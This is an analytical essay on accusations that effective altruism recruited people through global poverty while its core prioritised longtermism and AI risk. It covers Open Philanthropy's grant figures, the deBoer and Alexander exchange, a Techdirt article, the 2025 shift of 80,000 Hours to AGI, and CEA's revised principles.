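While promoting *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that it had taken him "a long time to come around to longtermism" and that the idea of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". Gleiberman quotes this as an example of the movement rewriting its history, and points out that he listed existential risk as a possible cause in forum posts from 2010 onwards. His account is compatible with those posts, because he was looking back to 2009 and could list a cause in 2010 without being convinced by it. But if he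 was a longtermist by 2012, he then spent several years as the movement's best-known spokesman without saying much about longtermism to general audiences. He may have had good reasons to write an introductory book about proven charities, but he chose what went into it, so "delay" is a poor description of the gap between what he thought and what the public heard.

Gleiberman notes that when leaders began to endorse AI work more openly, community members complained that CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were dictating priorities the wider membership didn't share. Many of those who objected seem to have drifted away since 2018. They followed the movement closely enough to argue with its leaders, yet the emphasis on AI seemed new to them, which also makes it harder to argue that only the public's picture was out of date. Gleiberman thinks they had misunderstood what they had joined. But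 they may equally have been right that the organisations had changed course, which would support the commenter who remembered a real shift.

A last contribution to the earlier thread distinguishes whether longtermism was present early from how much weight it had, two questions the others had conflated. The writer said that nobody denied longtermism had been part of the movement from the beginning, and that the concern was its shift from one cause among rough equals to dominating both funding and introductory material. Gleiberman's documents are strong evidence that longtermism was present early and that a few influential people already ranked it first. They are much weaker evidence of how much weight the organisations as a whole gave it in, say, 2012. Priorities could have shifted substantially across the movement even if some of its founders mostly changed how openly they talked.

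### The spending figures

Spending offers a check on priorities that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The mid-2022 discussion of introductory materials took place under a post whose author had asked whether effective altruism was now "just longtermism" and concluded that it wasn't. The author looked at grants by Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 60% of the money the movement spent in 2021:

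| Period | Largest recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2022 | Global health and development, with most of the money |
| January 2021 to mid-2022 | Global health and development first, risks from advanced AI a closer second, then criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare |

The author was responding to people who said that effective altruists cared only about longtermism, and wrote almost a year before Gleiberman published. But the figures also pose a problem for her argument. She writes that the movement "is not primarily concerned with" evaluating aid or encouraging donations to the poor, and that its leaders admit this. It is hard to see why the movement's largest funder would spend more on global health than on anything else for a decade if poverty relief were merely a way of attracting recruits. The growth in AI grants also supports the view that priorities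 really changed.

Total spending is a rough measure of what people care about. A charity can turn tens of millions of dollars into bednets almost immediately, but a young research field may not have enough qualified people to pay. A funder could think AI is the more important problem and still give more to health. The author acknowledged that the figures didn't cover all funding or reflect the community's priorities.

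The member who had examined the introductory materials also discussed spending on movement building, saying that in the first round of EA Grants, a CEA programme, longtermist projects received about sixteen times as much as global poverty and animal welfare projects combined. That is the only round with published data. Dalton apparently replied, defending some of the grants but regretting the programme's name. At the movement's London conference in 2022, the organisers emailed everyone about MacAskill's forthcoming book and gave out bookmarks advertising it. Another reader thought this proved little, because CEA would have promoted a book by one of the movement's founders whatever its subject.

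Dalton also said he wanted CEA's material to represent the range of views among people who had thought hard about how to choose between causes. He guessed that 70–80% of those views would favour longtermist work or work on existential risk. A commenter who described themselves as strongly longtermist objected that people who spend years comparing causes are likely to be those who find the question difficult and the unusual answers attractive, so surveying them would favour esoteric causes from the start. Dalton agreed that selection bias was a serious problem but preferred some such survey to relying on the judgement of CEA's staff.

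Gleiberman's distinction between public-facing and core EA fits CEA much better than Open Philanthropy. CEA trained the student groups and ran the conferences, and its head expected most expert opinion to favour the long-term future. Open Philanthropy funded much of that work, but also a great deal of medicine. A donor looking at the movement's grants in 2021 would reasonably have concluded that its main cause was global health, and a student taking the introductory course that it was longtermism.

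### Ambiguity in the idea itself

The remaining reply to Gleiberman in July accepted that the ambiguity was real but said that no one had needed to create it. The commenter wrote that effective altruism's central idea, doing as much good as possible with limited resources, is broad enough to lead to very different conclusions depending on what else one believes. Someone who thinks influencing the distant future is impossible or not worthwhile may end up supporting the charities GiveWell recommends or promoting economic growth. Someone who thinks it is possible and overwhelmingly important, and that reducing existential risk is the best way to do it, will end up working on AI safety.

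The argument is sound, though limited. It explains how two people can sincerely use the same words to mean quite different work, and it would apply even if no leader had ever thought about publicity. It also fits a movement whose members do disagree about these assumptions. Gleiberman treats the double meaning of "doing good" as deliberate, but a phrase this general would have had more than one meaning anyway.

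The breadth of the definition doesn't explain why the public so often heard about one of the two conclusions. A charity that says it "helps children" might run both clinics and schools without misleading anyone. But if all its advertisements show clinics while its directors put most of their effort into schools, a donor could fairly complain, even though "helping children" covers both. There were innocent reasons to use poverty as an example. It was easy to understand, there was good evidence about what worked, and Ord and MacAskill really were giving money to fight it. But some members also chose it because existential risk would put people off, as Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander said openly in 2015.

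The commenter seems to have seen part of this problem. They said that the movement's breadth made it "challenging and often awkward" to explain what effective altruists work on, and that nobody should describe the movement as though it supported only global health or only longtermism. They noted that Gleiberman herself cites the 2019 guide for local groups, which warns against this. But the guide isn't evidence of how many groups followed its advice, and organisers probably wrote the warning because some people were already describing the movement this way.

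Gleiberman and the commenter also disagree about who gains from the ambiguity. In Gleiberman's account it helps the speaker, who uses the good reputation of malaria charities to promote a less popular cause. The commenter found it a nuisance. These descriptions could both be accurate for different years, because a reputation for bednets helps a small movement find recruits but becomes a liability when people who know only about the bednets discover its other causes. In later Forum comments about raising money from wealthy people, Savoie described the same breadth, presented openly, as a strength, arguing that effective altruists have a "huge advantage" in being able to talk genuinely about several causes without pushing a single worldview. That advantage depends on the donor hearing about all of those causes.

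## What happened after the discussion ended

By December 2026 there was no sign that Gleiberman had published the larger study she had described as forthcoming or answered the Forum's comments, or that any named effective altruist had replied to her after the discussion ended. But people outside the movement kept making similar accusations, one of which built on her work, and two of the organisations she wrote about changed how they describe themselves.

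### The "shell game" exchange

The fullest defence of the movement against a charge like Gleiberman's was a reply to the essayist Freddie deBoer. In late 2023, soon after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, deBoer called effective altruism "a branding exercise that masquerades as an ethical project" in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. He began with CEA's definition of the movement as a search for the world's most pressing problems and the best ways to solve them. He argued that everyone who gives to charity sincerely is trying to do that, so the definition doesn't identify any particular philosophy. In his account, anyone who asks for specifics hears about the sentience of termites or an AI apocalypse. He concluded that the good parts of effective altruism, such as malaria prevention, don't need the movement, and that nothing unique to it is good.

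DeBoer and Gleiberman both think an agreeable phrase hides less agreeable content. But deBoer considers the phrase empty, and he describes the movement's "turn" to longtermism, the version of its history that Gleiberman set out to refute.

Scott Alexander answered deBoer in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defined an effective altruist as someone who gives away a fixed share of income, traditionally 10%, or works for a charity; thinks hard about which charities matter most, preferably with some rough arithmetic; and does these things instead of just agreeing with them. He guessed that fewer than a tenth of people get past each step, which would leave fewer than one in a thousand. He compared the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, which gives people who already want to stop drinking a structure that makes it easier. He doubted that he would have given much without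 the Giving What We Can pledge.

Alexander was also less troubled than most people by the split between poverty and existential risk. He thought that the calculations favour existential risk under many assumptions, and that anyone who had seriously tried the analysis had felt tempted by this conclusion. He described donors who spend ten hours at a spreadsheet comparing an existential risk charity with a malaria charity, give up, and donate to both.

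This part of his defence works fairly well against Gleiberman's history. If the same method can lead honest people from bednets to AI, or leave them undecided, then an interest in both causes isn't evidence of a plot. It helps much less with what recruiters told newcomers. If serious analysis usually makes existential risk tempting, experienced recruiters know that newcomers are likely to be drawn to it and could tell them so at the start. In 2015, Alexander himself had advised supporters of AI risk charities to keep fairly quiet about them in public.

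Effective altruism is both a philosophy and a social circle, and Bill Gates, for example, follows the philosophy without belonging to the circle. Alexander conceded that the movement might have handled the confusion between the two worse than some others, a concession Gleiberman could use. He would call the philosophy "Systematic Altruism" if clarity were all that mattered, and not "attractive-soundingness", but he doubted that a movement of its size could rebrand. Unlike Gleiberman, who blames strategy, he blamed the imprecision of language.

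Some readers of Astral Codex Ten came closer to Gleiberman's argument than deBoer had. One wrote that people who decide AI researchers matter more can't keep demanding respect for having once fed the hungry, but added that the movement probably hadn't done this. Another pointed out that GiveWell doesn't recommend charities without enough evidence to be confident in them, a test that work on existential risk from AI can't pass. This is essentially the double meaning of "evidence" that Gleiberman lists.

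A second reply to deBoer, *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, repeated Alexander's list of the movement's achievements, including about 200,000 lives saved and 400 million chickens moved to cage-free farms. These figures are a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that the movement is useful, but they don't address Gleiberman's criticism, because an organisation can save many lives and still give newcomers a poor idea of its priorities.

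### The Techdirt article

On 29 April 2024 the technology blog Techdirt published *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She argued that the movement had used global poverty to attract donors and recruits for a campaign about AI, and she relied on Gleiberman's paper for the distinction between public-facing and core EA.

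Weiss-Blatt wrongly called the paper "a dissertation". It is a discussion paper whose title page invites comments, and the mistake makes its provisional findings sound final and approved by examiners.

The article consists mostly of quotations from members of the movement. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that the parts of effective altruism unrelated to existential risk mattered only insofar as they brought people to "the actual plot". An anonymous former employee of one organisation reported in 2017 that colleagues had talked, with a "wink, nod", of using the issue of poverty to attract people. Sam Hilton, a community builder, wrote in 2020 that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours seemed to have "a hidden agenda" to push him towards AI.

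Yudkowsky's remark is as blunt as anything Gleiberman quotes, but he was speaking for himself and ran none of the Oxford organisations. Hilton's is more useful because it describes being on the receiving end. According to the commenter who called Gleiberman's critique "5 years too late", the problem had largely ended two years before Hilton wrote, although Hilton may have been describing earlier events. Both Hilton and the former employee were complaining, as were several of Gleiberman's own witnesses.

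Weiss-Blatt's conclusion is much stronger than this evidence supports. She wrote that the founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Gleiberman also calls the strategy deliberate, but she accepts that effective altruists believe they are doing good. Weiss-Blatt connected the history to current politics, saying effective altruists were lobbying governments to license AI developers and clamp down on open-source models. How the movement recruited people in 2012 has little to do with whether those policies are sensible.

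An anonymous reader pointed out a misleading quotation in Weiss-Blatt's conclusion, which quotes MacAskill as writing in 2012 that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". His sentence began with the condition "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", and according to the reader he was defending work on global health to people who already ranked existential risk higher. Weiss-Blatt had quoted the condition earlier in the article, but omitting it from the conclusion made a conditional claim read like an admission. Another reader thought the full sentence was just as damaging, because the words "of course" in it suggested that MacAskill agreed with the arguments. That is possible, but he also wrote in the same message that saving a life in a poor country was still a good thing to do.

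The first reader also objected that the article ignored that much of this criticism came from inside the movement and that most of the movement's money went to global health. Weiss-Blatt did quote internal critics, but she treated their complaints as evidence of a single plan.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). It had ranked AI first since 2016, but now wanted to put its "proactive effort" into AGI because AGI might arrive within a decade.

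This meant that 80,000 Hours would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep old articles on other causes online, perhaps less prominently, and still list other roles on its job board, but with a higher bar for including them. It also said that it would do less to build the effective altruism community, and named other organisations that could help, such as Animal Advocacy Careers. 80,000 Hours originally wrote "AGI by 2030" on the page but changed this in early 2026, explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

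The announcement largely settled whether 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its priorities, a question that had divided the 2023 working group. Niel Bowerman, a member of that group, had become chief executive in January 2024. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours hoped the explicit focus would make its site "more clear and transparent" about its views. Cody Fenwick, also on staff, said the existing site didn't fully reflect how urgent the organisation thought AI was, and that leaving it unchanged risked "failing to faithfully communicate our views about the world".

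Fenwick's admission partly supports Gleiberman. Nine years after 80,000 Hours first ranked AI at the top, its staff thought the site understated their views. But some of that mismatch was recent, because their views had grown stronger as most of them came to expect AGI much sooner than they would have predicted five years earlier.

Many members were unhappy with the announcement, though few accused 80,000 Hours of hiding anything. The most popular early reply, from a member writing as Rockwell, received 185 points, more than twice as many as the link to Gleiberman's paper. Rockwell found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under a separate name and keep the original as a "big tent" service, because people trusted the brand and nobody could easily replace it. Fenwick answered that a second website was still possible, but that the organisation first had to decide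 what to do with its existing staff and site.

A member writing as zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, argued under the 80,000 Hours post that the organisation shouldn't commit itself to a single cause because it "brings people in by appealing to a general interest in doing good". Existential risk was not the top cause of most effective altruists, and about 30% of them said in the movement's survey that they wouldn't have got involved if it had not focused on their own top cause. Koehler replied that the audience might well shrink, but that it was worth losing some of it to tell people how pressing the organisation thought AI was.

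Gleiberman would probably have noticed zdgroff's description of how 80,000 Hours attracts people. If its appeal was that general, readers who came for advice on doing good were always going to find that it ranked AI first. They can now read this on its strategy page. This change narrows the gap she described more than anything else the movement's organisations did in these years.

One part of the plan still resembles a funnel. 80,000 Hours decided to go ahead with a commercially published edition of its general career guide, partly because it expected the book to extend its reach and encourage an "impact mindset" that would also serve its "more narrow goals". Someone who picks up the book in a shop may not know about those goals, but 80,000 Hours stated its reasons publicly, and Fenwick said the guide explains its views on AI.

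The two versions of the announcement also use different vocabulary. On the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours asked "Are EA values still important?" and answered yes. On its own website, it asked whether the shift represented a change in values, answered no, and said the principles of effective altruism had "deeply informed" what it called "our core values". The values are much the same in both versions, and 80,000 Hours does not hide its connection to effective altruism in either. In Gleiberman's account, effective altruism was the acceptable public face and AI was the awkward interest behind it. By 2025, however, 80,000 Hours was putting AI first and mentioning effective altruism less to the general public than to members of the movement.

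A newcomer to the movement raised a separate complaint in *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, writing that 80,000 Hours' shift to AI might be justified but that the "lack of transparency and input" was worrying. In its announcement, the organisation was quite open about what it had decided and why. The complaint about input is fairer, because members who relied on the service learned of the decision only afterwards.

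### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps the broad name

CEA, by contrast, committed in 2024 to a "principles-first" approach under its new chief executive, Zach Robinson. This means promoting the movement's principles and letting people choose among causes. His chief of staff repeated the commitment in a comment on the 80,000 Hours announcement, adding that CEA agreed that AI risk was important and would try to fill some of the gaps.

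CEA later changed the movement's official introduction to match Robinson's list of principles. The introduction had listed prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit. The new list was scope sensitivity (giving more weight to problems that affect more individuals), impartiality, scout mindset (trying to see things as they are, even when the truth is unwelcome) and recognition of trade-offs.

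CEA didn't announce the change. A member who noticed it found the lack of an announcement odd, because the organisation had consulted people about an earlier set of principles in 2017 and invited other groups to endorse them. The member also disliked the jargon. Others mostly regretted the loss of the collaborative spirit, which one of them considered a major reason for the movement's success. CEA's staff said they had wanted the documents to be consistent, and restored collaboration as a paragraph in the essay.

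The members complained about process and wording, and the edit doesn't look like an attempt to hide a cause. But it does little to address the problem Gleiberman raised. A newcomer couldn't learn from the four principles how much of the movement's effort goes to AI, and "impartiality", the word she analysed most closely, is still there. The examples in the introduction, which include AI alignment, are more informative than the principles.

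A recent graduate criticised this openness in a Forum essay after attending a student summit where the meaning of "effective" was a suggested ice-breaker. The graduate argued that because the movement won't define the word, "almost any cause or action can be rationalised" as effective, and gave the example of shrimp welfare, which has serious funding and which many people find absurd. The graduate also thought that members who share a label but no goal end up competing for donations, so the movement may drift back to treating giving money as the main way to do good.

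The graduate's complaint is closer to deBoer's than to Gleiberman's, since nobody in the graduate's account gains from the vagueness. The graduate also underestimates how much the organisations exclude. A newcomer learns more from the organisations' choices than from any definition. The definition may allow almost anything, but GiveWell recommends only a few charities, and 80,000 Hours had just stopped researching most causes.

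Another member worried that the move towards AI was creating a new ambiguity. Their Forum essay, written after the 80,000 Hours announcement, described local groups that had dropped the name "effective altruism" and organisations that avoided talking about extinction for fear of putting off talented people. The reading for one popular introductory course on AI covered discrimination, copyright and invasions of privacy before it reached the dangers the author considered most serious. The author had met people who finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about existential risk. As the author understood it, the hope was that recruits would "catch on" once they had jobs in the field.

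If the description is accurate, "AI safety" now works much as Gleiberman said "doing good" once did, referring to familiar harms for newcomers and to extinction for those who stay. The description is based on one person's encounters, and the author admitted to fictionalising the retreat that prompted the essay. Koehler agreed that there were "some concerning signs", although she had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's usual plans were the best way to help the world.
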